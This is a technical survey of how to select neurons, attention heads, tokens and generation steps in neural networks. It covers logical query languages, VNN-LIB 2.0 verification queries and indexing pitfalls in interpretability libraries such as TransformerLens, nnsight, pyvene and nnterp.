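Open formulas in this language select inputs. One example in the paper starts from a refused credit application and is meant to select the most similar application that would score above 0.9. As written, the query returns nothing, because the networks compute continuous functions, so any application that scores above 0.9 has a slightly more similar one that also does. Replacing ">" with "≥" fixes this.

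The white-box language, FO(SUM), treats the network as a weighted graph, and its variables stand for neurons. $E(x,y)$ is true if there is an edge from $x$ to $y$, $w(x,y)$ is the weight on that edge and $b(x)$ is the bias of $x$. Formulas can also add up a quantity over all neurons that meet a condition, much as a database query in SQL adds up a column. For a network with one input, one hidden layer and one output, the output for the input value $val$ is

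$$eval = b(out) + \sum_{x\,:\,E(in,x)} w(x,out)\cdot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w(in,x)\cdot val + b(x)\big)$$

Let $eval_{-z}$ be the same expression with the extra condition $x \neq z$ under the sum, which leaves out neuron $z$. This open formula then selects the hidden neurons that hardly matter for the given input:

$$E(in,z) \;\wedge\; |eval - eval_{-z}| < \varepsilon$$

Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-3)$, its output is $F(x) = h_1 - h_2$, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

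| Input | Output | Without h1 | Without h2 | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | h2 |
| 5 | 8 | -2 | 10 | empty |

Like a single-node patch, the formula tests one neuron at a time, so it can select two neurons whose joint removal would change the output by more than $\varepsilon$.

A formula with two free variables selects edges. Grohe uses this to find the edges whose removal does not change the output for a given input. In the example with input 1, these are the edge into $h_2$ and the edge out of it.

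No black-box formula can select unimportant neurons, because two networks can compute the same function with different neurons. A query is model-agnostic if it gives the same answer for any two networks that compute the same function. All black-box queries are model-agnostic, and so are some white-box queries, such as "the output for this input is positive". The white-box query "the first hidden layer has more than a million neurons" is not model-agnostic.

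### What the white-box language can express

The main theorem of Grohe and colleagues says that, under certain conditions, the white-box language can express every statement that the black-box language can. Fix the number of inputs $m$ and the number of layers $\ell$. Then for every closed black-box formula $\psi$ that uses only linear arithmetic, there is a closed white-box formula $\varphi$ such that

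$$\psi \text{ is true of } F_N \iff \varphi \text{ is true of } N$$

for every ReLU network $N$ of that kind with one output, where $F_N$ is the function that $N$ computes. Linear arithmetic allows adding variables and multiplying them by constants, but not multiplying two variables together.

This is surprising because "for every x" in $\psi$ covers infinitely many numbers, while a variable in $\varphi$ can only stand for one of finitely many neurons. The proof works because a ReLU network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces. In the example, $h_1$ switches on at $x = 0$ and $h_2$ at $x = 3$, and a white-box formula can calculate both points from the weights as $-b(h)/w(in,h)$. To check that $F(x) \ge 0$ for every real $x$, the formula only has to use $F(0) = 0$, $F(3) = 6$, and the slopes of the outermost pieces, 0 on the left and 1 on the right. For networks with more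 inputs, the proof divides the input space into finitely many cells and represents each cell by a group of neurons.

The conditions exclude a good deal:

- **Nonlinear formulas.** Robustness is covered if $d$ adds up the changes to each input or takes the largest one, but not with ordinary Euclidean distance, which involves squares. The 2024 paper leaves the nonlinear case open.
- **Transformers.** Attention multiplies activations together, and its softmax uses exponentials. FO(SUM) has only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so it can't even compute GPT-2's output, though it could still describe GPT-2's weights.
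- **Networks of unknown depth.** If a white-box statement has to be model-agnostic for networks of every depth, it is either true of all of them or false of all of them. Even "$F(0) = 0$" is impossible to express. A formula can follow only a limited number of edges, and one can always lengthen a network with extra neurons that pass their input on unchanged.

The theorem also holds in only one direction. A white-box formula can express that the integral of $F$ from 0 to 1 is zero, but a black-box formula can't, even with nonlinear arithmetic. If $F$ is zero except for upward and downward spikes of equal size, its integral is zero exactly when there are as many upward spikes as downward ones. A black-box formula would therefore have to compare the two counts, which first-order logic over the reals can't do.

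Recursion removes the limit on depth for some queries. *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2026) adds rules that a program applies repeatedly until nothing changes. To evaluate a network, the program starts with every neuron's value undefined and in each round computes the values of the neurons whose inputs are already defined. Without restrictions, the numbers can become too large to write down in a reasonable amount of space. A version that limits multiplication runs in polynomial time, but it can't express every linear black-box query unless P = NP.

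All these results concern what a language can express. The formulas the proof produces are likely to be very complex, and Grohe and colleagues leave open how useful white-box queries can be in practice.

### Constraining a hidden value in VNN-LIB 2.0

Verification tools called solvers already answer some of these questions for real networks. A solver tries to prove that a property holds for all inputs in a range, instead of testing examples. Many solvers accept queries in a shared format called VNN-LIB, whose first version could refer only to the input and output of a single network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony et al., 2026) describes a new version that can also refer to several networks and to hidden values.

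Suppose an ONNX file contains the two-neuron network above, and the node that applies ReLU has an output named `relu_out`. Leaving out the line that states the format's version, this query concerns the second neuron:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [1,1])
  (declare-hidden H float32 [1,2] "relu_out")
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 2.0))
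(assert (>  H[0,1] 0.0))
```

The `declare-hidden` line names the value for use in the query and gives its number type, its shape and the name of the corresponding node output in the file. It refers to the output rather than the node because an ONNX node can have several outputs. `H[0,1]` is the second neuron, since VNN-LIB indices start at zero.

The solver searches for an input that makes all the assertions true at once. None exists here, because $h_2$ is zero for every input up to 3, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". This proves that the neuron stays off for every input from 0 to 2. If the upper limit were 5, the solver could return 4, an input that switches the neuron on.

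Adding `(assert (== H[0,1] 5.0))` to a query restricts the search to inputs that make the neuron 5 and leaves the network unchanged, whereas a patch would set the neuron to 5. Without the other assertions, the solver would return 8.

VNN-LIB matches inputs and outputs by their order in the model file, so a query can give them any names, such as `X` and `Y`. A hidden value's name must exactly match the one in the file, though, and exporting the model again may change it. A misspelled name, wrong type or wrong shape makes the query invalid, so a solver that follows the standard shouldn't treat the error as an empty selection.

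The number type affects what an answer proves. A `float32` query is about the rounded arithmetic that computers use. The type `real` lets solvers treat the network as an exact function of real numbers, as many do, but their answer may then be wrong for the network as it actually runs. The standard makes support for hidden values optional, so a solver may not accept queries that contain them.

A VNN-LIB query always has the form "is there an input such that...". To prove something for every input, one searches for a counterexample, as in the query above. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes a compiler that makes this conversion automatically. The compiler can't handle statements that nest "there is" and "for every", such as "there is an input around which the network is robust", although the black-box language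 can express them.

VNN-LIB also has no variables that stand for neurons, so it can test a statement about a chosen neuron but can't select neurons by a condition. To find every neuron in one of GPT-2 small's MLPs that stays off over some range of inputs, a researcher would have to write 3,072 queries, one per neuron.

The format can describe a question about L5H3. If an ONNX export stores the attention probabilities of layer 5 for a four-token prompt under the name `attn5_probs`, the declaration and the assertion are

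```
(declare-hidden A float32 [1,12,4,4] "attn5_probs")
(assert (> A[0,3,3,0] 0.9))
```

With a suitable input declaration, this lets a user ask whether any prompt makes head 3 give more than 90% of its attention from the fourth token to the first. The question is much harder to answer than to write, because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 6.4 quintillion four-token prompts.

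## Selecting heads, neurons, tokens and generation steps

A name or path identifies a whole tensor, but the query of L5H3 is only part of one. To select it, a researcher also needs its position in the row of numbers that GPT-2's attention layer computes for each token.

### One head in a fused layer

The module `transformer.h.5.attn.c_attn` outputs 2,304 numbers for each token: 768 for the queries, then 768 for the keys and 768 for the values. Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2* splits this output into these three parts and reshapes each part into heads of 64 numbers. Let $p$ be 0 for queries, 1 for keys and 2 for values. Head $h$ then occupies columns $768p + 64h$ to $768p + 64h + 63$.

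| Part of head 3 | Columns | Python slice |
|---|---|---|
| query | 192 to 255 | `192:256` |
| key | 960 to 1023 | `960:1024` |
| value | 1728 to 1791 | `1728:1792` |

Python slices leave out their end point, so `192:255` would return 63 numbers without an error. In nnsight, this reads all three vectors at every token:

```
with model.trace(prompt):
    qkv = model.transformer.h[5].attn.c_attn.output
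    q = qkv[:, :, 192:256].save()
    k = qkv[:, :, 960:1024].save()
    v = qkv[:, :, 1728:1792].save()
```

For one prompt of ten tokens, `qkv.reshape(1, 10, 3, 12, 64)[:, :, 0, 3]` gives the same query vectors without the arithmetic. The order of the last two sizes matters, because `reshape(1, 10, 3, 64, 12)[:, :, 0, :, 3]` also gives 64 numbers per token, but takes them from columns 3, 15, 27 and so on up to 759, which mixes all twelve heads.

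Other models arrange their fused layers differently. Pythia-160M has the same sizes as GPT-2 small but stores each head's query, key and value next to each other, so columns 192 to 255 hold the query of head 1.

TransformerLens does the splitting itself. At the hook point `blocks.5.attn.q.hook_out`, the tensor has a separate dimension for heads, and `[:, :, 3]` selects the query for head 3. The library's documentation also lists a hook point for the fused output, `blocks.5.attn.qkv.hook_out`. But the code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/generalized_components/joint_qkv_attention.py* (2026) computes queries, keys and values with three separate layers and never calls the fused layer, so a hook there probably never runs.

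The head dimension isn't always in the same place. A comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* calls keeping track of indexes and dimensions the "biggest footgun and source of bugs" in that code, and lists these layouts:

| Activation | Dimensions | Index for head 3 |
|---|---|---|
| query, key, value, and the mixture of values | prompt, token, head, entry | `[:, :, 3]` |
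| a head's output after $W_O$ | prompt, token, head, entry | `[:, :, 3]` |
| attention scores and probabilities | prompt, head, query token, key token | `[:, 3]` |

`[:, :, 3]` is also a valid index for a table of attention probabilities, where it returns the fourth token's attention probabilities in all twelve heads. The documentation for the newer class, `TransformerBridge`, lists attention probabilities without the prompt dimension, which would put the head first, so it's best to print the shape before choosing an index.

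The effect of changing a slice of `c_attn` also depends on which slice it is. Setting the query of L5H3 to zero makes all its scores zero, so the softmax turns them into equal weights and the head still outputs the average of the values available to it. At the tenth token, each of the ten tokens gets a weight of 0.1. Setting the key to zero at every token has the same effect, while setting the value to zero at every token removes the head's contribution.

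### Weights of a head or neuron

GPT-2's `Conv1D` layers compute $xW + b$, so each row of $W$ belongs to an input and each column to an output. The weight of `c_attn` is therefore 768 × 2,304, and the columns for head 3 are the same as in the activations:

```
attn = model.transformer.h[5].attn
W_Q = attn.c_attn.weight[:, 192:256]      # 768 x 64
W_K = attn.c_attn.weight[:, 960:1024]     # 768 x 64
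W_V = attn.c_attn.weight[:, 1728:1792]    # 768 x 64
b_Q = attn.c_attn.bias[192:256]           # 64
W_O = attn.c_proj.weight[192:256, :]      # 64 x 768
```

The last line selects rows because the heads' results are the inputs of `c_proj`. The bias of `c_proj` has no slice for head 3 because the layer adds it once for all heads.

PyTorch's standard `Linear` layer stores its weight the other way round, with one row per output. When TransformerLens splits `c_attn` into three `Linear` layers, it transposes the weights, so the query weights of head 3 become rows 192 to 255 of a 768 × 768 matrix. Because this matrix is square, selecting columns 192 to 255 by mistake raises no error. Selecting the wrong dimension is easier to notice in the fused matrix, because slicing its rows gives a 64 × 2,304 result instead of the expected 768 × 64.

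Removing a head shifts the indices of the columns after it. The pruning code in Hugging Face's *modeling gpt2 mq*, a variant of GPT-2, removes the head's columns from the query, key and value parts of `c_attn` and its rows from `c_proj`. Without head 3, `c_attn` has 2,112 outputs, the keys start at column 704, and columns 192 to 255 hold the query of the old head 4.

The input of `mlp.c_proj` contains the activations of the MLP's 3,072 neurons, with neuron $n$ at entry $n$. Column $n$ of the weight of `mlp.c_fc` determines what the neuron reads from the residual stream, and row $n$ of the weight of `mlp.c_proj` determines what it writes back. A selection can include non-adjacent neurons. For example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues invert Llama-3-8B's output by activating three neurons.

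PyTorch treats ranges and lists of indices differently. If `x` holds the activations, `part = x[:, :, 192:256]` shares memory with `x`, so a later `part[:] = 0` also changes `x`. But `part = x[:, :, [10, 500, 2000]]` makes a copy, so `part[:] = 0` doesn't change `x`. Assigning directly to the selection, as in `x[:, :, [10, 500, 2000]] = 0`, changes `x` in both cases.

### Query heads that share a key and value

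Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. This reduces the number of keys and values the model has to keep in memory. Llama-3-8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so each key-value head serves four query heads. Query head $h$ uses key-value head

$$\left\lfloor \frac{h}{32/8} \right\rfloor = \left\lfloor \frac{h}{4} \right\rfloor$$

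which is 3 for query head 13. Query heads 12 to 15 all use that one.

The formula depends on how the code matches query heads to key-value heads. TransformerLens uses PyTorch's `repeat_interleave`, which repeats each key-value head four times in a row, giving 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on. PyTorch's `repeat` would instead repeat the whole sequence from 0 to 7 four times, so query head 13 would get key-value head 5.

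Each head in Llama-3-8B is 128 numbers wide, and the model has separate `Linear` layers for queries and keys. The query weights of head 13 are rows 1664 to 1791 of `q_proj.weight`, and the key weights it uses are rows 384 to 511 of `k_proj.weight`. Taking rows 1664 to 1791 of `k_proj.weight` instead returns an empty tensor, because that matrix has only 1,024 rows. The same mistake is harder to notice for query head 5, because it returns the weights of key-value head 5, which serves query heads 20 to 23.

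With Llama's sizes, a layer that fused the query, key and value projections would have 6,144 columns, with 4,096 for queries and 1,024 each for keys and values. TransformerLens splits fused layers into three equal parts by default, which would treat half of the query columns as keys. The library accepts a custom splitting function for these models.

Changing key-value head 3 affects query heads 12 to 15, which share it. A new key changes their attention probabilities and therefore their outputs, while a new value changes their outputs without changing their attention probabilities in that layer. If the model's answer changes, you can't tell from this experiment which of the four heads was responsible.

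A researcher can change head 13 alone by editing its query, its attention probabilities or its mixture of values. They can also change only the key that head 13 uses, once `repeat_interleave` has given each query head its own copy. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues likewise copy a node for each node that uses its output. Some fused kernels never make these copies, so the researcher has to switch to eager attention.

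TransformerLens can also give each head its own copy of the attention layer's input, so a researcher can change one head's input. In the code for fused layers, the option `use_attn_in` makes one copy for each query head, and the key-value heads use the first few of these copies. In a model with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, changing copy 3 alters the query of head 3 and also the keys and values that query heads 12 to 15 use. The option `use_split_qkv_input` avoids this by making separate copies for queries, keys and values.

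### Finding the right token

A token's index depends on how the tokenizer splits the text and on any padding. The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" has five words but seven tokens in GPT-2, because "Eiffel" becomes " E", "iff" and "el". "The Great Wall is in" has five tokens. To run both prompts in one tensor, a program has to fill up the shorter one with padding tokens, either on the right or on the left:

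```
index               0     1      2     3      4      5    6
Eiffel              The   E      iff   el     Tower  is   in
Wall, right-padded  The   Great  Wall  is     in     pad  pad
Wall, left-padded   pad   pad    The   Great  Wall   is   in
```

With right padding, tokens keep the index they have without padding, but the last token is at index 6 in one row and index 4 in the other, so the common expression `[:, -1]` reads a padding token in the second row. With left padding, `[:, -1]` selects the last token in every row. Other negative indices also count back from the last token, so "Tower" and "Wall" are both at -3. Positive indices shift by the amount of padding, which can change when someone adds a longer prompt to the batch.

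Right padding is convenient for reading activations because a token in GPT-2 can attend only to earlier tokens, so padding at the end doesn't affect the real ones. Generation needs left padding because language models aren't trained to continue from padding tokens, as BOINC AI's *Generation with LLMs* explains. The program must also pass an attention mask, or the real tokens will attend to the padding before them.

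Left padding also makes a token's index in the tensor differ from its position in the text. In an example from PyTorch, three padding tokens precede a prompt of five tokens, and the position numbers are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. The first real token is at index 3 but has position 0. Wrong position numbers change GPT-2's embeddings and every activation that follows. Hugging Face's `generate` computes the numbers from the attention mask, but an ordinary forward pass may count from the left edge, padding included. Passing the correct `position_ids` explicitly prevents this error.

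When a tokenizer splits a word, researchers usually select its last piece. At " E", GPT-2 has not yet seen "iff" or "el", so only the state at "el" can depend on the whole word. Hugging Face's fast tokenizers can find that token from its place in the text:

```
enc = tokenizer("The Eiffel Tower is in")
last = prompt.index("Eiffel") + len("Eiffel") - 1
enc.char_to_token(last)        # 3, the token "el"
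```

Here `prompt` is the same text that went into the tokenizer. Counting words instead would give 1, the token " E".

Some experiments need to select every token of a word or name. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, describe a library for interventions and use it to repeat a well-known study of where GPT-2 XL stores facts. They add noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" in the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", then restore one part of the model at a time to see which parts bring back the answer. The name has three words but four tokens, because "Needle" is split in two, so they add noise at indices 0 to 3. Adding noise to only the first three tokens would leave "le" intact as a clue.

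If a name in one prompt has more tokens than the corresponding name in another, the words after it fall at different positions. Copying activations between positions with the same index then pairs unrelated words. Researchers can choose prompts with matching token counts or list the pairs of positions by hand. Pairing the last tokens of the two names usually makes sense, but the earlier tokens may have no counterpart.

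### Positions during generation

A language model generates text one token at a time, with a forward pass for each. Most programs use a key-value cache. With the cache, Hugging Face's GPT-2 code joins the stored keys and values to the new ones in each attention layer, so passes after the first only need to process the newest token.

For a ten-token prompt, the tensors in layer 5 have these shapes:

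| Step | Tokens processed | Residual stream | Attention probabilities | Residual stream without a cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | positions 0 to 9 | 1 × 10 × 768 | 1 × 12 × 10 × 10 | 1 × 10 × 768 |
| 1 | position 10 | 1 × 1 × 768 | 1 × 12 × 1 × 11 | 1 × 11 × 768 |
| 2 | position 11 | 1 × 1 × 768 | 1 × 12 × 1 × 12 | 1 × 12 × 768 |

Suppose a hook changes the residual stream at "Tower", index 4. It works in step 0. In step 1 the tensor has only one token, so what happens next depends on how the researcher wrote the index:

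- `x[:, 4] = 0` stops the program with an error.
- `x[:, 4:5] = 0` selects nothing and changes nothing.
- `x[:, 0] = 0`, which in step 0 changes the first token of the prompt, now changes the newest token, and it will do so at every later step.

In the attention probabilities, the last dimension still covers the whole text, so its index 4 refers to "Tower" at every step. The dimension before it has shrunk to length one. Hugging Face also offers a static cache, which reserves space for keys and values in advance. The unused space comes after the text, so the last key index may not be the newest token.

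With a cache, the edit at "Tower" has to run only once. Later layers compute their keys and values for "Tower" from the changed residual stream, and the cache stores them, so the edit continues to influence every new token. Without a cache, each step recomputes the prompt, so the edit has to run each time. An experiment whose hook applies only to the first pass can therefore give different results with and without a cache.

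Generating five tokens takes five passes, the first of which processes the prompt. The last pass outputs the fifth token, which never goes through the model and so has no activations to select. The rule of one token per step has exceptions, such as speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass.

### Prompts and steps in nnsight

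nnsight has a construct for each of these dimensions. An `invoke` block selects a prompt:

```
with model.trace() as tracer:
    with tracer.invoke("The Eiffel Tower is in"):
        a = model.transformer.h[5].attn.c_attn.output[:, -3, 192:256].save()
    with tracer.invoke("The Great Wall is in"):
        b = model.transformer.h[5].attn.c_attn.output[:, -3, 192:256].save()
```

The model processes both prompts together, but each block gives access only to the rows of its own prompt. Row 0 in the second block is the prompt about the Great Wall, although it is row 1 of the full batch. The blocks don't change token positions, so the researcher still has to allow for padding. With left padding, `a` is the query vector of L5H3 at "Tower" and `b` is the one at "Wall".

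For generation, `tracer.iter` selects the steps. This collects the newest query vector of L5H3 from each of five passes:

```
with model.generate(prompt, max_new_tokens=5) as tracer:
    queries = nnsight.save([])
    for step in tracer.iter[:5]:
        qkv = model.transformer.h[5].attn.c_attn.output
        queries.append(qkv[:, -1, 192:256])
```

The index -1 is right in every pass, with or without a cache. nnsight's documentation recommends a range with a fixed end, such as `[:5]`, so that any code after the loop still runs. The first entry in `queries` comes from the last token of the prompt, so the range should start at 1 if only generated tokens are being studied.

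### Slices as configuration in pyvene

In the examples above, the researcher has to know that L5H3 starts at column 192. In pyvene, the researcher describes the slice in a configuration, and the library does the arithmetic. This reads the head's mixture of values at "Tower" in the Eiffel prompt:

```
pv_gpt2 = pv.IntervenableModel({
    "layer": 5,
    "component": "head_attention_value_output",
    "unit": "h.pos",
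    "intervention_type": pv.CollectIntervention}, model=gpt2)

z = pv_gpt2(
    base=tokenizer(prompt, return_tensors="pt"),
    unit_locations={"base": pv.GET_LOC((3, 4))})[0][-1]
```

The layer and component identify the tensor. The unit determines what the locations index, here heads and then positions, so `(3, 4)` selects head 3 at position index 4. The `subspaces` argument selects entries within the vector. *Introduction to pyvene* (Wu, 2024) uses `subspaces=[0]` to read the first of a head's 64 numbers. It calls this number neuron 0 of the head, though it is unrelated to the MLP's neurons.

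The equivalent slice in nnsight is `model.transformer.h[5].attn.c_proj.input[:, 4, 192:256]`. It is shorter but works only for GPT-2's layout and head width. In pyvene, the researcher specifies the layer, head and token position, and the library finds the module and reshapes its input into heads.

Wu's tutorial sets the output of the first MLP to zero at location 3 of "The capital of Spain is" in both styles, once with a configuration and once with a function that multiplies `[:, 3, :]` by zero. The outputs match. The tutorial calls location 3 "the third token", but index 3 is the fourth token, "Spain".

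The configuration's settings can be misleading. In another of Wu's examples, the unit is the default, `pos`, but the locations 0 to 11 select the twelve heads, because `pos` refers to the tensor's second dimension, which holds the heads in a table of attention probabilities. Similarly, `subspaces=1` normally selects the second entry of a vector, but if the configuration divides the vector into the ranges 0 to 127 and 128 to 255, it selects all 128 entries of the second range. If the configuration leaves out the layer and component, pyvene uses the output of layer 0 without raising an error.

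pyvene can also select a time step in a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time with the same module. An ordinary hook would run at every item. pyvene's hooks count the calls and act only at the chosen one, so a researcher can copy the state at step 6 of one sequence into step 3 of another.

Descriptions of pyvene conflict on whether users can choose which generation steps to change. Wu and colleagues write that interventions can target any selected decoding step, whereas Stanford NLP's *pyvene.models.intervenable_base.IntervenableModel* describes `generate` as supporting only basic interventions in the prompt. The paper's main example adds a multiple of the embedding for "happy" to every MLP output at every generation step, and the model tells a more cheerful story. This shows that users can apply the same change at every step, but not that they can select a single step,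 such as the third. nnsight's `tracer.iter` is the clearer choice for selecting individual steps.

Wu and colleagues' main argument for configurations is that researchers can save and share them, while interventions written as code exist only in the script. But a saved configuration can leave out part of the selection. One public configuration on Hugging Face selects the outputs of layers 0 and 2 and sets the unit to `pos`, but it doesn't list token positions because pyvene receives those when the model runs. Anyone repeating the experiment also needs the prompts and the token positions.

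Code can express selections that a fixed list of locations can't. For example, a researcher may want to switch off L5H3 only at tokens where it gives more than half of its attention to the first token. In nnsight this is an ordinary comparison on the attention probabilities. In pyvene it takes a custom function, and Wu promises saving and loading only for the built-in types of intervention. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that pyvene's support for complex schemes makes it less efficient. A configuration suits repeating the same kind of slice over many layers, heads and positions, while a selection that depends on the activations is easier to write as code.

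## Writing one query for many architectures

Nearly all the module paths in the previous sections work only on GPT-2. The path `transformer.h.5.attn` matches nothing in Llama, where the attention block of layer 5 is `model.layers.5.self_attn`. To run an experiment on several models, a researcher needs either a separate query for each or a shared set of names.

| Part | GPT-2 | Llama | TransformerLens | nnterp |
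|---|---|---|---|---|
| token embedding | `transformer.wte` | `model.embed_tokens` | `embed` | `embed_tokens` |
| list of layers | `transformer.h` | `model.layers` | `blocks` | `layers` |
| attention in a layer | `attn` | `self_attn` | `attn` | `self_attn` |
| MLP in a layer | `mlp` | `mlp` | `mlp` | `mlp` |
| final normalization | `transformer.ln_f` | `model.norm` | `ln_final` | `ln_final` |
| unembedding | `lm_head` | `lm_head` | `unembed` | `lm_head` |

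The names in the last two columns stay the same from model to model. A library can provide such names by reimplementing each model in its own code, or by keeping the original code and translating the names.

### Reimplementing each model

TransformerLens originally reimplemented models in a single class, `HookedTransformer`, which has settings for the differences between GPT-style models. The developers convert each model's weights to fit this class. According to TransformerLens' *Getting Started*, this lets users run the same interpretability code on another model by changing the model's name.

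The main drawback is the work of reproducing the forward pass of every new architecture. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls adding models the biggest pain point of the first two versions and says support for new models lagged behind the field.

A reimplementation can also differ from the original in ways that are easy to miss. Layer norm divides by $\sqrt{\text{variance} + \epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is normally tiny. The post *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* includes code for loading a GPT-2 that works without layer norm. The model still contains layer norm modules, but with an $\epsilon$ so large that they divide every input by practically the same number. `HookedTransformer` overwrites $\epsilon$, which would turn normalization back on. The code therefore sets $\epsilon$ to $10^{12}$ in every layer norm and compares the outputs with the original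 model's.

Small numerical differences matter more in mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. These have several MLPs per layer, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. A rounding difference can make the router send a token to a different expert. For Mixtral at half precision, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports logit errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002. It suggests using higher precision or leaving the original weights unprocessed.

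### Wrapping the original model

Version 3 of TransformerLens, released in April 2026, introduced `TransformerBridge`, which runs Hugging Face's own code. An adapter for each architecture maps shared names to the original modules. For GPT-2 the mapping includes these entries:

```
embed    ->  transformer.wte
blocks   ->  transformer.h
unembed  ->  lm_head
```

The adapter also assigns each part a component type, such as "attention with fused queries, keys and values", which determines its hook points. Asking for `blocks.5` then returns Hugging Face's `transformer.h[5]` with hook points added.

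This takes much less work per model. Bryce Meyer, the previous maintainer, said in a comment on Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding* that version 2 supported 200 models. According to Larson, version 3.0 launched with support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models. Larson is also working on a tool that uses Claude to draft new adapters.

Wrapping improves fidelity but doesn't guarantee it. The bridge recomputes attention step by step to provide hook points for the scores, so a mistake in that code or in an adapter can still change the results. The developers therefore test each adapter's outputs against Hugging Face's. Wrapping also makes a query depend on Hugging Face's code. If an update renames a module, someone has to update the adapter, whereas a reimplementation is unaffected.

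### Old and new hook names

The bridge uses `hook_in` and `hook_out` for the input and output of every component, which changes many of the old names:

| Value in layer 5 | `HookedTransformer` | `TransformerBridge` |
|---|---|---|
| residual stream before the layer | `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre` | `blocks.5.hook_in` |
| queries of all heads | `blocks.5.attn.hook_q` | `blocks.5.attn.q.hook_out` |
| output of the MLP | `blocks.5.hook_mlp_out` | `blocks.5.mlp.hook_out` |

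Some names, including `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern`, are the same in both.

TransformerLens' documentation is inconsistent about when the old names work. According to the migration guide, they work on a newly loaded bridge, but according to *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, they work only after calling `enable_compatibility_mode()`. Calling it with `no_processing=True` is safe in either case. New scripts should use the new names because the old ones may disappear in version 4.

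An old name may also refer to a different tensor. In `HookedTransformer`, `attn.hook_result` holds each head's output after $W_O$, with a separate dimension for heads. TransformerLens's list of hook names shows it as an alias for `attn.hook_hidden_states`, which has no head dimension. If the list is right, `[:, :, 3]` now selects the fourth of 768 entries instead of head 3.

### The same name with a different value

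By default, `HookedTransformer` changes a model's weights when it loads them. The bridge keeps the original weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which applies the same changes. The same query can therefore return different numbers in the two classes, even if the name and shape match.

One of these changes folds layer norm into the layer that follows it. Layer norm subtracts the mean of its input, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned scale $w$ and adds a learned bias $b_{LN}$. The last two steps are linear, so the next linear layer can absorb them. If that layer has weights $W$ and bias $b$, the new ones are

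$$W' = \mathrm{diag}(w)\,W, \qquad b' = b + b_{LN}W$$

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, 7 and 3. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 2, so normalizing gives (1, -1). Let the scale be (3, 1), the biases zero and the next layer's weights (4, 2).

| Version | Output of layer norm | Weights of the next layer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | (3, -1) | (4, 2) | 3 × 4 - 1 × 2 = 10 |
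| folded | (1, -1) | (12, 2) | 1 × 12 - 1 × 2 = 10 |
| folded and centred | (1, -1) | (5, -5) | 1 × 5 + 1 × 5 = 10 |

The last row includes another default step, which subtracts the mean of the folded weights, here 7. This doesn't change the result because the normalized input sums to zero. *Further Comments*, a page in TransformerLens' documentation, derives both steps for layers of any size.

Folding helps with methods such as direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each component adds to a logit. Code written for `HookedTransformer` can multiply the normalized residual stream by the unembedding and ignore the scale of the final layer norm, because the unembedding weights already include it. With the original weights in the example, the same code would give 1 × 4 - 1 × 2 = 2 instead of 10. This is why TransformerLens recommends compatibility mode for direct logit attribution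 and the logit lens.

For L5H3, folding layer norm changes the stored matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, but the query and key vectors stay the same apart from rounding. The value vectors do change, because TransformerLens also moves their bias $b_V$ elsewhere. A head's attention weights add up to one, so the bias passes through the mixture unchanged:

$$\sum_j A_{ij}(x_jW_V + b_V) = \sum_j A_{ij}\,x_jW_V + b_V$$

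Here $x_j$ is the input after layer norm. The bias always adds the same vector, $b_VW_O$, to the head's output. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* describes how the library sums these constants over all heads and puts the total in the layer's output bias.

This can change the result of an experiment. The `remove_head` function shown earlier sets L5H3's mixture of values to zero. With the original weights, this also removes the constant $b_VW_O$, but with the processed weights the constant stays because it is now in the layer's bias. Copying the mixture from another prompt instead avoids this difference because the constant is the same in both runs.

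Another change subtracts the average logit from every logit. In a vocabulary of two tokens, logits of 5 and 3 become 1 and -1. The probabilities and the difference between the logits stay the same, but an experiment that measures only the logit for "Paris" gives different results.

Some of the changes are wrong for Llama, which uses RMSNorm. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square without first subtracting the mean, so it turns (7, 3) into about (1.30, 0.56), which doesn't add up to zero. The folded weights (12, 2) then give 16.7, but the centred weights (5, -5) give 3.7. The scale can still be folded in, but according to TransformerLens' reference, centring should be turned off for RMSNorm.

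Compatibility mode changes the weights in place, so you have to reload the model to get the originals back. For a comparison, it's safest to load two copies.

### nnterp's shared names

nnterp also wraps Hugging Face's models, using nnsight's option for renaming modules. Dumas gives these renaming rules for GPT-2:

```
"transformer": "model",  "h": "layers",  "model.layers": "layers",
"attn": "self_attn",     "transformer.ln_f": "ln_final"
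```

The shared names are close to Llama's, so Llama itself needs little renaming. The original names continue to work too.

Renaming doesn't solve every problem, because a layer returns a tensor in some models and a tuple in others. nnterp therefore has accessors that always read or set the tensor itself. This code gets the residual stream after layer 5 in any supported model with at least six layers:

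```
model = StandardizedTransformer(model_name)
with model.trace(prompt):
    resid = model.layers_output[5].save()
```

`model.layers[5].output` gives the user whatever the layer returns. `attentions_output` and `mlps_output` work like `layers_output`, and each has a counterpart for inputs. nnterp tests the accessors when it loads a model, and these tests showed that the return values of Llama's and Qwen's layers had changed.

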